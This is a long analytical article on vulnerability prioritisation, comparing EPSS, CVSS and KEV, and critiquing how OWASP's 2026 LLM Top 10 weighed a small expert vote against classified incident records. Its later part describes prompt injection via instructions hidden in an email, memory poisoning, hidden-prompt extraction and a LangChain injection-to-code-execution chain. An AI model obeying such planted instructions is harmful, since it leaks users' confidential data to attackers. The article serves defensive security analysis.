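| Vulnerabilities | Chance of at least one exploited | Expected number exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 100 |

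If each vulnerability has a 1% chance of being exploited, increasing the number of vulnerabilities from 300 to 10,000 raises the expected number exploited from three to 100, but raises the probability that at least one is exploited by only five percentage points. Cross-site scripting had 25,177 vulnerabilities in the study. Even if each had a one in 10,000 chance of being exploited, the probability that at least one would be exploited is 92%.

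The 0.90 rank correlation between a weakness's number of vulnerabilities and its probability of exploitation makes frequency rankings look better than they are. Some agreement is built into the formula, because adding a vulnerability with any chance of exploitation raises the weakness's probability. If every vulnerability had the same 1% chance, the correlation would be 1, even though attackers had no preference for any weakness. The correlation also does not show how small the differences in probability become among the largest categories.

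Mell and colleagues similarly recommend using frequency to measure how often developers introduce a weakness, and their probability metric to measure whether attackers are exploiting it. The probability is most useful for less common weaknesses, where it can still vary. For the most common ones, the expected number or share of vulnerabilities exploited would be more informative.

### OWASP's categories and ten years of disclosures

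An earlier study, Sane's *Is the OWASP Top 10 list comprehensive enough for writing secure code?* (2020), also relied on frequency. It compared OWASP's 2017 web Top 10 with counts of the weaknesses in NVD records from 2010 to 2019. Buffer overflow was the most common weakness, followed by cross-site scripting, whereas OWASP had ranked injection first and cross-site scripting seventh. Sane concluded that OWASP's list wasn't comprehensive enough.

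Only two of Sane's ten most common weaknesses match the specific types assigned to OWASP's categories, and one of those counts only if "CWE 84" is a mistake for CWE-89, SQL injection. Exact matching understates the overlap, though, because Sane's list includes broad labels for access control and cryptographic problems, which OWASP covered under narrower types. As Sane acknowledges, NVD also includes desktop programs, operating systems and other software outside the scope of a web list.

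Sane's counts measure disclosure, so closer agreement with them would not necessarily have made OWASP's list a better guide to attacks. If OWASP had copied Sane's top ten in 2017, it would have kept cross-site request forgery, which ranked tenth but rarely appears in KEV, and left out deserialisation, which attackers went on to exploit heavily.

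## Predicting exploitation one vulnerability at a time

A ranking of weaknesses can guide training and code review, but it doesn't show which disclosed vulnerabilities a company should patch this month. Companies have to choose, because on average they fix only about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, according to earlier research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). For a long time most companies relied on severity scores and expert opinion. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the probability of exploitation instead.

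### Why a high CVSS score is a poor guide

The usual CVSS score doesn't change when someone publishes working attack code. High scores are also too common to show which vulnerabilities attackers are likely to exploit. About half of all vulnerabilities score 7 or more, but according to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited only about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year.

Jacobs and colleagues (2023) compared vulnerability scores on 1 December 2022 with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. Patching every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more would have covered 33.5% of those attacked. That is about 28,000 patches, or 15% of all the vulnerabilities. A random 15% would have covered about 15% of those attacked, so CVSS did better than chance. But about 94% of the patches would have gone to vulnerabilities with no recorded attack in those 30 days.

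A high cut-off also misses many flaws that attackers use. 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides* tracks 1,812 vulnerabilities in KEV, and 64% of them score below 9.0.

### How EPSS works

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes EPSS scores free of charge. The 2023 paper describes how the third version produced them:

1. The developers collected 1,477 variables about each vulnerability. These included its age, its vendor, its weakness type, the components of its CVSS score, words in its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code to exploit it.
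2. Four organisations supplied records from sensors around the world. For each vulnerability and each day, the developers recorded "yes" if any sensor had detected an attempt to exploit it. Failed attempts counted, as did attempts against systems that didn't have the flaw.
3. A machine-learning algorithm used a year of these records to build a series of decision trees, with each new tree reducing the errors left by the earlier ones.
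4. The finished model gave each vulnerability a probability that sensors would record at least one attempt in the next 30 days.

FIRST publishes new scores every day, so a vulnerability's score can rise soon after attack code appears. The original version forecast exploitation over a whole year, but practitioners found that impractical because they plan patches about a month ahead.

To evaluate the forecasts, the developers pick a threshold and flag every vulnerability that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers went on to target, and recall is the share of targeted vulnerabilities that were flagged. In the December 2022 test, a threshold of 0.36 flagged 3.5% of all vulnerabilities, with a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%. That works out to about 6,700 flagged vulnerabilities, of which attackers targeted about 5,300. They also targeted about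 2,500 that were not flagged. Lowering the threshold to 0.088 raised recall to 82% but doubled the number of vulnerabilities to patch.

The area under the precision-recall curve combines the results from all thresholds into one number. EPSS scored 0.78 and CVSS 0.05. Random guessing would have scored about 0.04, the share of vulnerabilities attacked that month, so by this measure CVSS was barely better than guessing.

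The probabilities themselves were also fairly accurate. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.016, compared with about 0.040 for a forecaster who gave every vulnerability a 4% chance.

The fifth version came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which now develops the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that this version scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with about 0.025 for random guessing. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.78 from 2022, because the test data differ and the developers have since widened their definition of exploitation activity.

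### Patching by CVSS or by EPSS

#### A comparison of cut-offs

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two patching rules on the same set of about 239,000 vulnerabilities. One rule is to patch everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The other is to patch everything above an EPSS cut-off that catches roughly the same share of the vulnerabilities attacked in the following 30 days as the first rule does.

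| Rule | Vulnerabilities to patch | Share of all vulnerabilities | Share of attacked ones caught | Share of patches that fix an attacked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | about 121,000 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS v4 cut-off | about 14,000 | 6% | about the same | 47% |

No company runs all of this software, but the proportions show how much work each rule creates. The CVSS rule catches three-quarters of the attacked vulnerabilities mainly because it flags half of all vulnerabilities.

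This test favours EPSS in one respect, because the model's developers ran the test and defined an attack by the same kind of sensor record that they had trained the model to predict.

#### The newest evaluation

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) instead measured whether CISA later added a vulnerability to KEV. They reconstructed each vulnerability's CVSS and EPSS scores as of 30 days after publication and excluded vulnerabilities already in KEV. They then took the top 5% by each score and checked which ones CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

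| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Number selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS on the 2025 vulnerabilities. It caught 14 that CVSS missed, while CVSS caught three that EPSS missed. If both scores had been equally likely to catch each of those 17, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance tests because related vulnerabilities may not be independent. The 2026 split of four to three is too close to favour either score.

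The CVSS results also depend heavily on how ties are broken. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 of them fit into the top 5%. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the earliest published, but other choices could have caught from three to nine of the 40. For early 2026, the range was one to five. EPSS probabilities are much finer-grained, so ties did not affect its results.

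Both scores missed more than half of the vulnerabilities later added to KEV (21 of 40 in 2025 and six of 11 in 2026). Less than 1% of the vulnerabilities that EPSS selected from the 2025 group entered KEV in time, whereas Empirical Security reported a precision of 47%. Most of that gap probably comes from measuring different outcomes, because sensors record attempts against thousands of vulnerabilities a month and CISA adds only a few hundred a year to KEV.

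Waiting 30 days also left out most of the urgent cases. CISA added 132 vulnerabilities from the 2025 group to KEV within about seven months of their publication, and 92 of them were already there by day 30.

The CVSS and EPSS scores of one vulnerability, CVE-2025-68613, moved in opposite directions. A week after its publication on 19 December 2025, its CVSS score was 9.9 and its EPSS score only 0.035, but both put it in the top 5%. By day 30, NVD had issued its own CVSS score of 8.8, which took the vulnerability out of the CVSS selection, and its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA listed it on 11 March 2026.

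### How KEV compares with other records

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts a failed attack or an attack on a honeypot as the evidence of exploitation required for a KEV entry. It doesn't count scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates it.

CISA adds vulnerabilities to its KEV catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation, according to SC Magazine's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*. Longer delays must therefore arise mostly because nobody has reported the attacks yet or because no remedy exists. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* found that the median time from publication to a KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. These averages probably cover only recent vulnerabilities, since Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* found that 94 of the 241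 vulnerabilities added in 2025 had identifiers from 2024 or earlier. They also measure the delay from publication, not from the first attack.

Private catalogues are larger. VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities to its list in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*), more than three times as many as CISA added to KEV. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 4,599 vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's list, about two and a half times the 1,812 that 0dayNews counts in KEV. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* gives a median of 80 days from publication to listing in the first half of 2026, down from 120. That is much longer than the five days Rapid7 gives for KEV, possibly because VulnCheck's list includes more old vulnerabilities.

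The gap between KEV and the sensor data is wider still. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that patching everything in KEV in December 2022 would have fixed only 5.9% of the vulnerabilities attacked that month. But the sensor data count a vulnerability as attacked after a single attempt, and Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited vulnerabilities never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, so the 5.9% figure doesn't mean that KEV missed 94% of the danger.

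KEV's entry conditions exclude some vulnerabilities that matter, and gaps in the CVE catalogue cause it to miss others. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known vulnerabilities that had reserved CVE identifiers but no published entry.

The US government now combines KEV with other information. In June, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to prioritize vulnerabilities by four factors: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the vulnerability is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. EPSS scores are not among them. ExecutiveGov reports that this directive replaced two earlier ones, one that required agencies to fix KEV entries and an older one on internet-facing systems.

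### Estimating past exploitation

EPSS can give a low score to a vulnerability that attackers are already using, because its developers deliberately exclude the sensors' record of past attacks from its inputs. When they tried including it, the model gave low scores to everything without a recorded attack, which made it less useful for spotting new targets. They advise using evidence of exploitation where it exists and EPSS otherwise. The third version did use some evidence of past attacks, since a KEV listing was one of its inputs.

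In the NIST paper *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) proposed using old EPSS scores to estimate whether a vulnerability has already been exploited. They take its score at the start of each 30-day period since it was first scored, and scale down the last score if its period is incomplete. They combine these scores using the formula that Mell and colleagues had used for weaknesses, but apply it to successive periods for one vulnerability instead of to many vulnerabilities of one type. The result is a lower bound on the probability that attackers have already exploited the vulnerability.

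In one example, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16 over 20 periods, but the estimated probability that attackers had exploited it at some point was 0.70.

Mell and Spring call the result a minimum because a first attack makes later ones more likely, which EPSS doesn't fully take into account. But the result is a minimum only if the monthly scores aren't too high. A score of 2% in each of 60 months gives an estimate of 70%, but if the true monthly chance was 1%, the correct figure is 45%.

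The method is better at estimating how many vulnerabilities attackers have exploited than at identifying which ones. For 66,125 vulnerabilities published since March 2023, it gave an expected total of 1,006 exploited, or 1.5%. But a list of every vulnerability with an estimate above 0.1 would have included no more than 60% of KEV. Attackers exploit some of the many vulnerabilities with very low estimates, and the method can't show which.

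Several hundred vulnerabilities had estimates close to 1, and many were missing from the lists of exploited vulnerabilities that Mell and Spring checked. CISA could investigate those first. The method's margin of error is unknown, because no public dataset records when attackers first exploited each vulnerability.

### Objections to EPSS

#### Sensor bias

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the network sensors behind the third version are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, industrial equipment or cars, and detect only the attacks they have been programmed to recognise. The sensors also can't distinguish researchers' tests from criminals' attacks, although the developers believe tests make up a small share. The fourth version added records of malware and detections on individual machines, which should reduce the bias towards network attacks.

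#### Opacity

Anyone can download the scores, but the model and much of its data are private. A member of the EPSS working group, writing for the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, says that members have no special access to the model's workings and no formal oversight of its development. The same writer warns that the companies donating data or labour could stop at any time. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* notes that the model seems to have already lost its Twitter counts, after the site ended free access to its data in 2023.

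Empirical Security also has a commercial interest. Its *Empirical Foundation* calls EPSS "the floor" while advertising a paid model with hourly updates. This makes independent tests such as Martinuz and Ceravolo's more valuable, though it doesn't make the free scores wrong.

#### Flaws that nobody has disclosed

EPSS can score only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, so it could not have warned defenders in advance about exploitation that began on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. Garrity found such early exploitation for 28.96% of the vulnerabilities VulnCheck added in 2025. The share was 23.43% in the first half of 2026.

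EPSS also can't help a developer whose code isn't finished, because flaws in that code have no identifiers yet. A list of weaknesses can still help the developer decide what to check. For example, attackers often exploit OS command injection, so it makes sense to check how a new program builds its commands. These lists are also useful for a company's own website, because its flaws don't have identifiers either.

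### What made these forecasts possible

The developers of EPSS needed shared identifiers to combine records from different sources. One company's sensors might detect an attack, another organisation might publish the attack code, and NVD might describe the flaw. The CVE identifier links all three records to the same vulnerability, so the developers don't have to work out the match themselves.

The developers also needed an outcome with a date and a yes-or-no answer. The question "Did a sensor record an attempt against this vulnerability between 1 and 30 December?" leaves much less room for argument than "Is injection a more serious risk than broken access control?" The answer doesn't measure the scale of the harm, but the developers can check a forecast within a month.

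Finally, the developers had many outcomes to learn from. The data for the third version included 6.4 million records, each marking a day on which sensors detected an attempt to exploit a particular vulnerability. These records covered 12,243 vulnerabilities over six and a half years. FIRST also keeps an archive of its daily scores, which let Martinuz and Ceravolo check old forecasts without the developers' help. But they could not tell which score did better in early 2026, because only 11 of the 15,141 vulnerabilities in their comparison later entered KEV.

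## The Top 10 for LLM applications compared with 6,639 recorded incidents

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). When the first edition came out in 2023, there were hardly any incidents to learn from. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the risks had been purely theoretical then. The third edition, from August 2026, is the first in which recorded incidents influenced the ranking.

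### Two editions made by voting

The LLM list was modelled on the web Top 10 from its first draft. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls collecting research on LLM security in spring 2023 and summarising it with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list, asked for a draft in the same format, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder.

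OWASP says nearly 500 experts then worked on the list, more than 125 of them actively. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. Smaller teams then examined each entry, and the public could comment. The threats that lost the vote would make a good comparison group, because if attackers later used them as often as the chosen ten, the voting did little to predict exploitation. But OWASP doesn't name them in its account of the process.

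Practitioners' votes also decided the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories, renamed one and changed the places of eight.

| Category | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that makes the model behave in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | Vote and incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaching people who shouldn't have it | 2 | 2 | Vote and incidents |
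| Excessive agency | Giving the model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 | 3 | Vote and incidents |
| Supply chain | Compromised or unsafe third-party models, data and software | 3 | 4 | Vote and incidents |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data or training that shape a model | 4 | 5 | Vote alone |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or exhausts the service | 10 | 6 | Vote alone |
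| Misinformation | False output credible enough to influence a decision | 9 | 7 | Vote and incidents |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Revealing the instructions and other material a developer gives the model out of the user's sight | 7 | 8 | Vote and incidents |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the stores of text that a model searches for relevant passages | 8 | 9 | Vote alone |
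| Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it | 5 | 10 | Vote and incidents |

Rich Harang, a specialist in LLM security who had contributed to the first edition but not the second, criticised the 2025 categories in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He was glad the list existed and thought the entries on prompt injection and output handling were good. He mainly objected that several categories overlapped or had misleading names. He would have divided vector and embedding weaknesses among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain, and he thought the list did not adequately distinguish supply chain from data poisoning. He found the name "system prompt leakage" misleading because he thought the danger was developers believing the prompt could be kept secret, rather than the leak itself. He considered misinformation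 worth warning about but "not really strictly a security issue".

Harang also thought some of the advice didn't match the threats. The poisoning entry left out what he considered the most important protection, controlling who can change the training data. He presented these criticisms as one person's opinion after a first reading. The overlaps between categories still matter for any test of the list, because anyone counting incidents by category has to decide where each one belongs.

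### How the incidents became a ranking

Lambros and Wilson (2026), the two leads of the 2026 edition, carried out such a count in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. Of these, 6,297 came from three vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of news about AI-related harms and controversies.

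They sorted the records into 20 candidate categories. Ten were the 2025 entries, six were new risks that the working group was following but had left off the list for now, and four were narrower risks that it had folded into existing entries.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. To measure how often the labels were right, a human reviewer checked 1,200 records, labelling each one from its text alone before seeing the models' votes and making a final decision.

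Precision, the share of records in a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection and for supply chain, 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. The last figure fits Harang's complaint that the category's boundaries are unclear, although Lambros and Wilson found that the models mostly confused it with data poisoning, which wasn't among the three categories he would have moved it to.

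#### Correcting a count by hand

A raw count can be too high because the classifier put the wrong records in a category, or too low because it missed some that belonged there. The basic correction is:

estimated true count = observed count × precision / recall

Recall is the share of a category's true cases that the classifier finds. Suppose the classifier files 200 records under a category, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. Then 200 × 0.80 = 160 of the records belong there. Those 160 are 40% of the true cases, so the estimated total is 160/0.40 = 400.

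With a precision of 13% and the same recall, the estimate would be 200 × 0.13/0.40 = 65. Lower precision reduces the estimate, and lower recall increases it. In one passage, Lambros and Wilson mistakenly write that categories with low precision receive "large upward corrections".

The correction becomes very unreliable for the AIAAIC records. Lambros and Wilson hadn't checked precision for these records, so they assumed a value centred on 50%. They also hadn't measured recall directly for 16 of the 20 categories, and assumed it was about 1%. With those values, 100 AIAAIC records in a category become 100 × 0.50/0.01 = 5,000.

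But the whole corpus has only 342 AIAAIC records, so the classifier can't have missed thousands of them. The figure would make sense as an estimate of incidents that never reached the database, but Lambros and Wilson don't define recall that way. Their assumed recall also has a very wide 90% range, from about 0.05% to 2.9%, so even with precision fixed at 50%, those 100 records could represent anywhere from about 1,700 to 98,000 incidents.

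Their full model draws 16,000 plausible combinations of error rates and true incident rates, and ranks the categories in each. A category's place in the incident ranking is its median rank across the draws, and the spread of its ranks gives a 90% interval.

#### Blending the two rankings

The expert ranking came from a survey in which about 29 people scored the importance of each candidate risk. Lambros and Wilson put the survey results and the incident rates on a common scale, then weighted the survey 75% and the incidents 25%. They ranked data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses by the survey alone, because they couldn't estimate how many incidents of those kinds the classifier had missed.

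A simplified calculation using ranks instead of scores shows how much the weights matter. Prompt injection ranked first in the survey and 12th in the incident data, so its blended score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Misinformation ranked 13th in the survey and second in the incident data, so its score is 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. With equal weights, the scores would be 6.5 and 7.5. Misinformation would rank above prompt injection only if the survey's weight fell below about 45%.

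According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus, and they didn't want one noisy year of incident data to override practitioners' judgement. That is reasonable given such uncertain data, but it also means the incidents had little chance of overturning the vote.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

The expert and incident rankings agreed only weakly. Lambros and Wilson measured agreement beyond chance with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. For the 17 categories they could measure, kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the agreement could be due to chance, though moderate agreement is also possible.

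These five categories showed the largest disagreements (90% intervals in brackets):

| Category | Expert rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting instructions in what an agent remembers) | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation (attacks through a standard connection between models and tools) | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
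| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised LLM abuse (deliberate use of AI to do harm) | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

#### Prompt injection outside the top ten

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP stated in the 2026 edition that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Its median rank is outside the top ten, but the interval is 4 to 18, so the data are also compatible with fourth place.

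Prompt injection's 12th place is also out of 20 candidates, ten of which weren't eligible for places of their own because the working group had already left six off the list and merged four into other entries. If only the ten eligible categories had been ranked, prompt injection would have been in the top ten however few incidents it had.

#### Misinformation near the top

Misinformation ranks high largely because of the AIAAIC records, which make up about 5% of the labelled corpus and have the least reliable corrections. Lambros and Wilson estimate a 99% probability that the two rankings disagree about misinformation. They caution that this figure doesn't measure how underrated the risk is, and that a better-measured corpus would be more likely to change misinformation's rank than that of any other entry.

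OWASP nevertheless concluded from it, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when a model's output triggers other software, and that this happens more often than voters assumed. The records don't seem to support that explanation. Lambros and Wilson trace the large number of misinformation incidents to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. A political deepfake can do serious harm, but it doesn't involve a model giving a wrong answer that another program acts on.

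They also found that misinformation, weaponised abuse and attacks through images, video or audio overlap too much to separate reliably, since a deepfake spreading political lies fits all three categories. If Harang is right that misinformation isn't really a security issue, voters may have ranked it low because they were asked about security, while AIAAIC recorded harms of every kind.

Mend.io, a security vendor, went further in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, claiming that, according to the incident record, "the most expensive failures" involve no attacker. But the ranking is based on incident counts and includes no cost data, and people who make deepfakes often use AI to deceive deliberately.

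#### How much the incident data changed

Lambros and Wilson write that a quarter of the weight is enough to move a risk a full tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely. But it didn't move prompt injection or misinformation that far. Prompt injection finished in the top three in 99% of their 16,000 draws, and misinformation reached the top five in fewer than 5%.

Unbounded consumption had the largest rise on the list, climbing four places from tenth to sixth. The rise came from the vote alone, with no contribution from the incident data. Invicti describes excessive agency as the biggest climber, but it rose only three places.

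Lambros and Wilson divide the ten entries into a top two, a middle three and a bottom five. They don't rank the last four against each other because their positions overlap so much, but OWASP's published list numbers them, from misinformation in seventh place to improper output handling in tenth. Misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh is therefore weak evidence that it has become more important relative to the entries around it.

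The decision to leave out the six new candidates may have affected the list more than the incidents did. Respondents ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth and MCP tool interface exploitation seventh, but neither got its own entry. Lambros and Wilson argue that expert opinion should count for more than incident numbers when a threat is new, and by that reasoning both had a good case for inclusion. OWASP did address these risks in part, by widening the prompt injection entry to cover persistent memory and by keeping a separate list for agents.

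Accounts also differ on where the vote and the incidents agreed best. Lambros and Wilson single out sensitive information disclosure, which was near the top of both rankings. In the September press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, names excessive agency instead. Invicti makes both claims in the same article. The agreement on sensitive information disclosure needs some caution because the classifier put too many records into that category and two others. Lambros and Wilson believe their correction removes this excess.

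### What the records contain

About 95% of the labelled records come from vulnerability databases. The analysis calls them incidents, but most are disclosed flaws, not attacks. The incident ranking is therefore closer to the CVE counts behind the 2007 web Top 10 than to the breach records in Snyk's study. Like those CVE counts, it is biased towards flaws that researchers look for and know how to report.

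Many of the records aren't about LLMs, because Lambros and Wilson searched the databases for AI-related keywords, which also brought in other kinds of AI software. The three models marked 2,394 records, 36% of the total, as out of scope. Even if all 342 AIAAIC records were out of scope, at least 2,052 of these must have come from the vulnerability databases. So most of them can't be, as Lambros and Wilson describe them, real harms from other AI systems, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate.

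The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 863 records classified as weaponised LLM abuse. Lambros and Wilson attribute the number to a broad definition that includes disinformation, synthetic media and deepfakes. But at least 521 of those records must have come from vulnerability databases, which are unlikely to contain many deepfakes. Some may be ordinary software flaws that the classifier had to assign to a category.

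That is possible because the analysis describes the classifier in two ways. In one description, three models vote and can mark a record as out of scope. In the other, the classifier used for the 2026 ranking gives every record a category, including the roughly 38% of the human-checked records that belong in none. There were probably two sets of labels. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the second kind of classifier inflates the crowded categories, but they conclude from further tests that the ranking order holds.

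The list's coverage is hard to judge from this corpus, because a list of LLM risks shouldn't be expected to cover incidents such as a flaw in facial recognition software. About 64% of the records fit at least one of the 20 candidate categories, and the share that fit the ten published entries must be lower. A fair figure would be based only on the records that involve an LLM, including any that fit none of the candidates.

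A next step would be to check which of the 6,297 flaws attackers have exploited, using KEV or EPSS. This is difficult because Lambros and Wilson replaced the original CVE and GitHub identifiers with their own, so nobody can automatically match their labels to those catalogues. Researchers could match some records by their text, which is available for 6,142 of the 6,639. Releasing the original identifiers would be much simpler and would allow a test of the LLM list like the one MITRE's data made possible for the CWE Top 25.

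### Twenty-nine respondents

The answers of about 29 people account for three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking, but much of the coverage suggests a far larger vote. Invicti contrasts the incident data with "the judgment of hundreds of practitioners". ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders described hundreds of practitioners giving their views on what matters most. On its page for the edition, published on 3 August, OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing the guide.

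Both numbers could be right, since hundreds of people may have drafted entries, reviewed text or commented while only about 29 scored the risks. Only the scores entered the formula. The web Top 10's surveys had far more respondents but were used to choose only two entries each time.

A small survey can still give a clear answer when respondents agree strongly. Prompt injection's interval in the expert ranking is only 1 to 2, so a few more voters would probably not have moved it. Misinformation's rank is less certain, with an interval of 9 to 16. The intervals don't measure whether the respondents resembled practitioners in general. If most came from companies selling protection against prompt injection, for example, a larger sample of the same kind would repeat the bias. Lambros and Wilson don't describe how they chose the respondents, although they acknowledge that voters may favour risks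 they have read about recently or that ranked highly the year before.

### Robust to what?

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" despite the weak agreement, by which they mean that using a different classifier doesn't change the order. They compared their existing classifier with four other models under rules fixed in advance. It scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common categories equally, while the other models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. None of the four improved the incident ranking by more than chance could explain.

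This is evidence about the incident ranking. It can't show that the expert ranking is robust, because the experts' votes don't depend on the classifier. In the burglary example, if the town had made its list by polling residents, replacing the clerks who sort the police reports wouldn't change the list, whether or not it matched how burglars got in.

Three of the four competing models were Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, the same models named earlier as the classifier, and the fourth was a Mistral model from November 2024. Much stronger models were available by August 2026, so the result doesn't show that the best classifiers of the time would have left the order unchanged.

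Lambros and Wilson also compared the classifier's ranking with one based on the human-checked records and found a rank correlation of 0.918, so the classifier seems to order the categories much as the reviewer did. But both sorted the same records, which were mostly disclosed flaws, so the correlation doesn't show that the order matches real attacks.

The reviewer's labels are uncertain too. One person, the project's author, made all 1,200 decisions, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. When labelling from the text alone, the reviewer disagreed with the models' consensus on about 900 records (75%). After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer overruled them on only 553. If both figures cover all 1,200 records, the reviewer switched to the models' answer on at least 347. The reviewer may have noticed something new after seeing the votes, or may have deferred to them.

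Lambros and Wilson also had an interest in the result, because they lead the list they were testing. Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*). Lambros and Wilson disclose most of the weaknesses described here, call the work exploratory and ask for independent review. They also published the labels, including the reviewer's first and final decisions, so others can check much of the work.

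### The defence effect

OWASP explains the gap on prompt injection in the edition by arguing that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, prompt injection deserves first place because it would cause many more incidents if teams defended against it less.

This could be true, but a low incident count can't establish it, because a risk that attackers rarely exploit would also produce few incidents. Invicti nevertheless concludes that the low count means "the defenses are working", and Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs much the same.

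The analysis attributes the low incident count for prompt injection to defenders' work against it, and the low counts for persistent memory poisoning and MCP exploitation to how new those risks are. Each explanation is plausible, but if any low count can be explained in a way that supports the vote, the incident data can hardly ever be evidence against it.

What security experts say about the defences is also in some tension with the defence effect. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that LLMs receive instructions and data through the same channel, so each defence makes an attack less likely without ruling it out. SQL injection has a more dependable remedy, the parameterised query, which keeps a user's input separate from the database command. Wilson said attackers were improving their techniques faster than models were learning to detect them. If so, good detection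 seems unlikely to explain the shortage of incidents.

Defences could still limit the harm from injections that succeed. An attacker gains little from an application that can read only one customer's record. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth described this as turning a breach into "a log entry". If many developers restrict their applications like this, successful injections could be common while serious incidents remain rare.

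#### Recorded under another name

Another possibility is that incidents often begin with prompt injection but are recorded under what it led to. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant reads them and sends the attacker a confidential file. The record could go under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, but the classifier must choose one. Snyk faced the same problem with the Ubuntu forums breach.

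One example is CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in LangChain Core, a toolkit for building LLM applications. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a model produce specially crafted data, which LangChain then deserialised, allowing the attacker to run code. This could be classified as prompt injection, based on the first step of the attack, or as improper output handling or insecure deserialisation, based on the faulty code.

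Lambros and Wilson found a similar overlap with hidden context exposure, because attackers often extract a model's hidden instructions to write a better injection. Their correction for classifier error doesn't solve this problem, because the reviewer also gave each record a single final label. If the reviewer and the classifier both filed a record under disclosure, the correction would treat that label as right.

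The chosen databases may omit further cases. A company that fixes an injection flaw in its own chatbot may never create a public record of it, however serious the flaw, just as a bank may not when it fixes a flaw in its own website.

#### Telling the explanations apart

Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish the defence effect from mislabelling and from a lack of attacks. More than one of these explanations could be partly right.

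| Evidence | If defences explain the low count | If labels explain it | If attackers seldom use injection |
|---|---|---|---|
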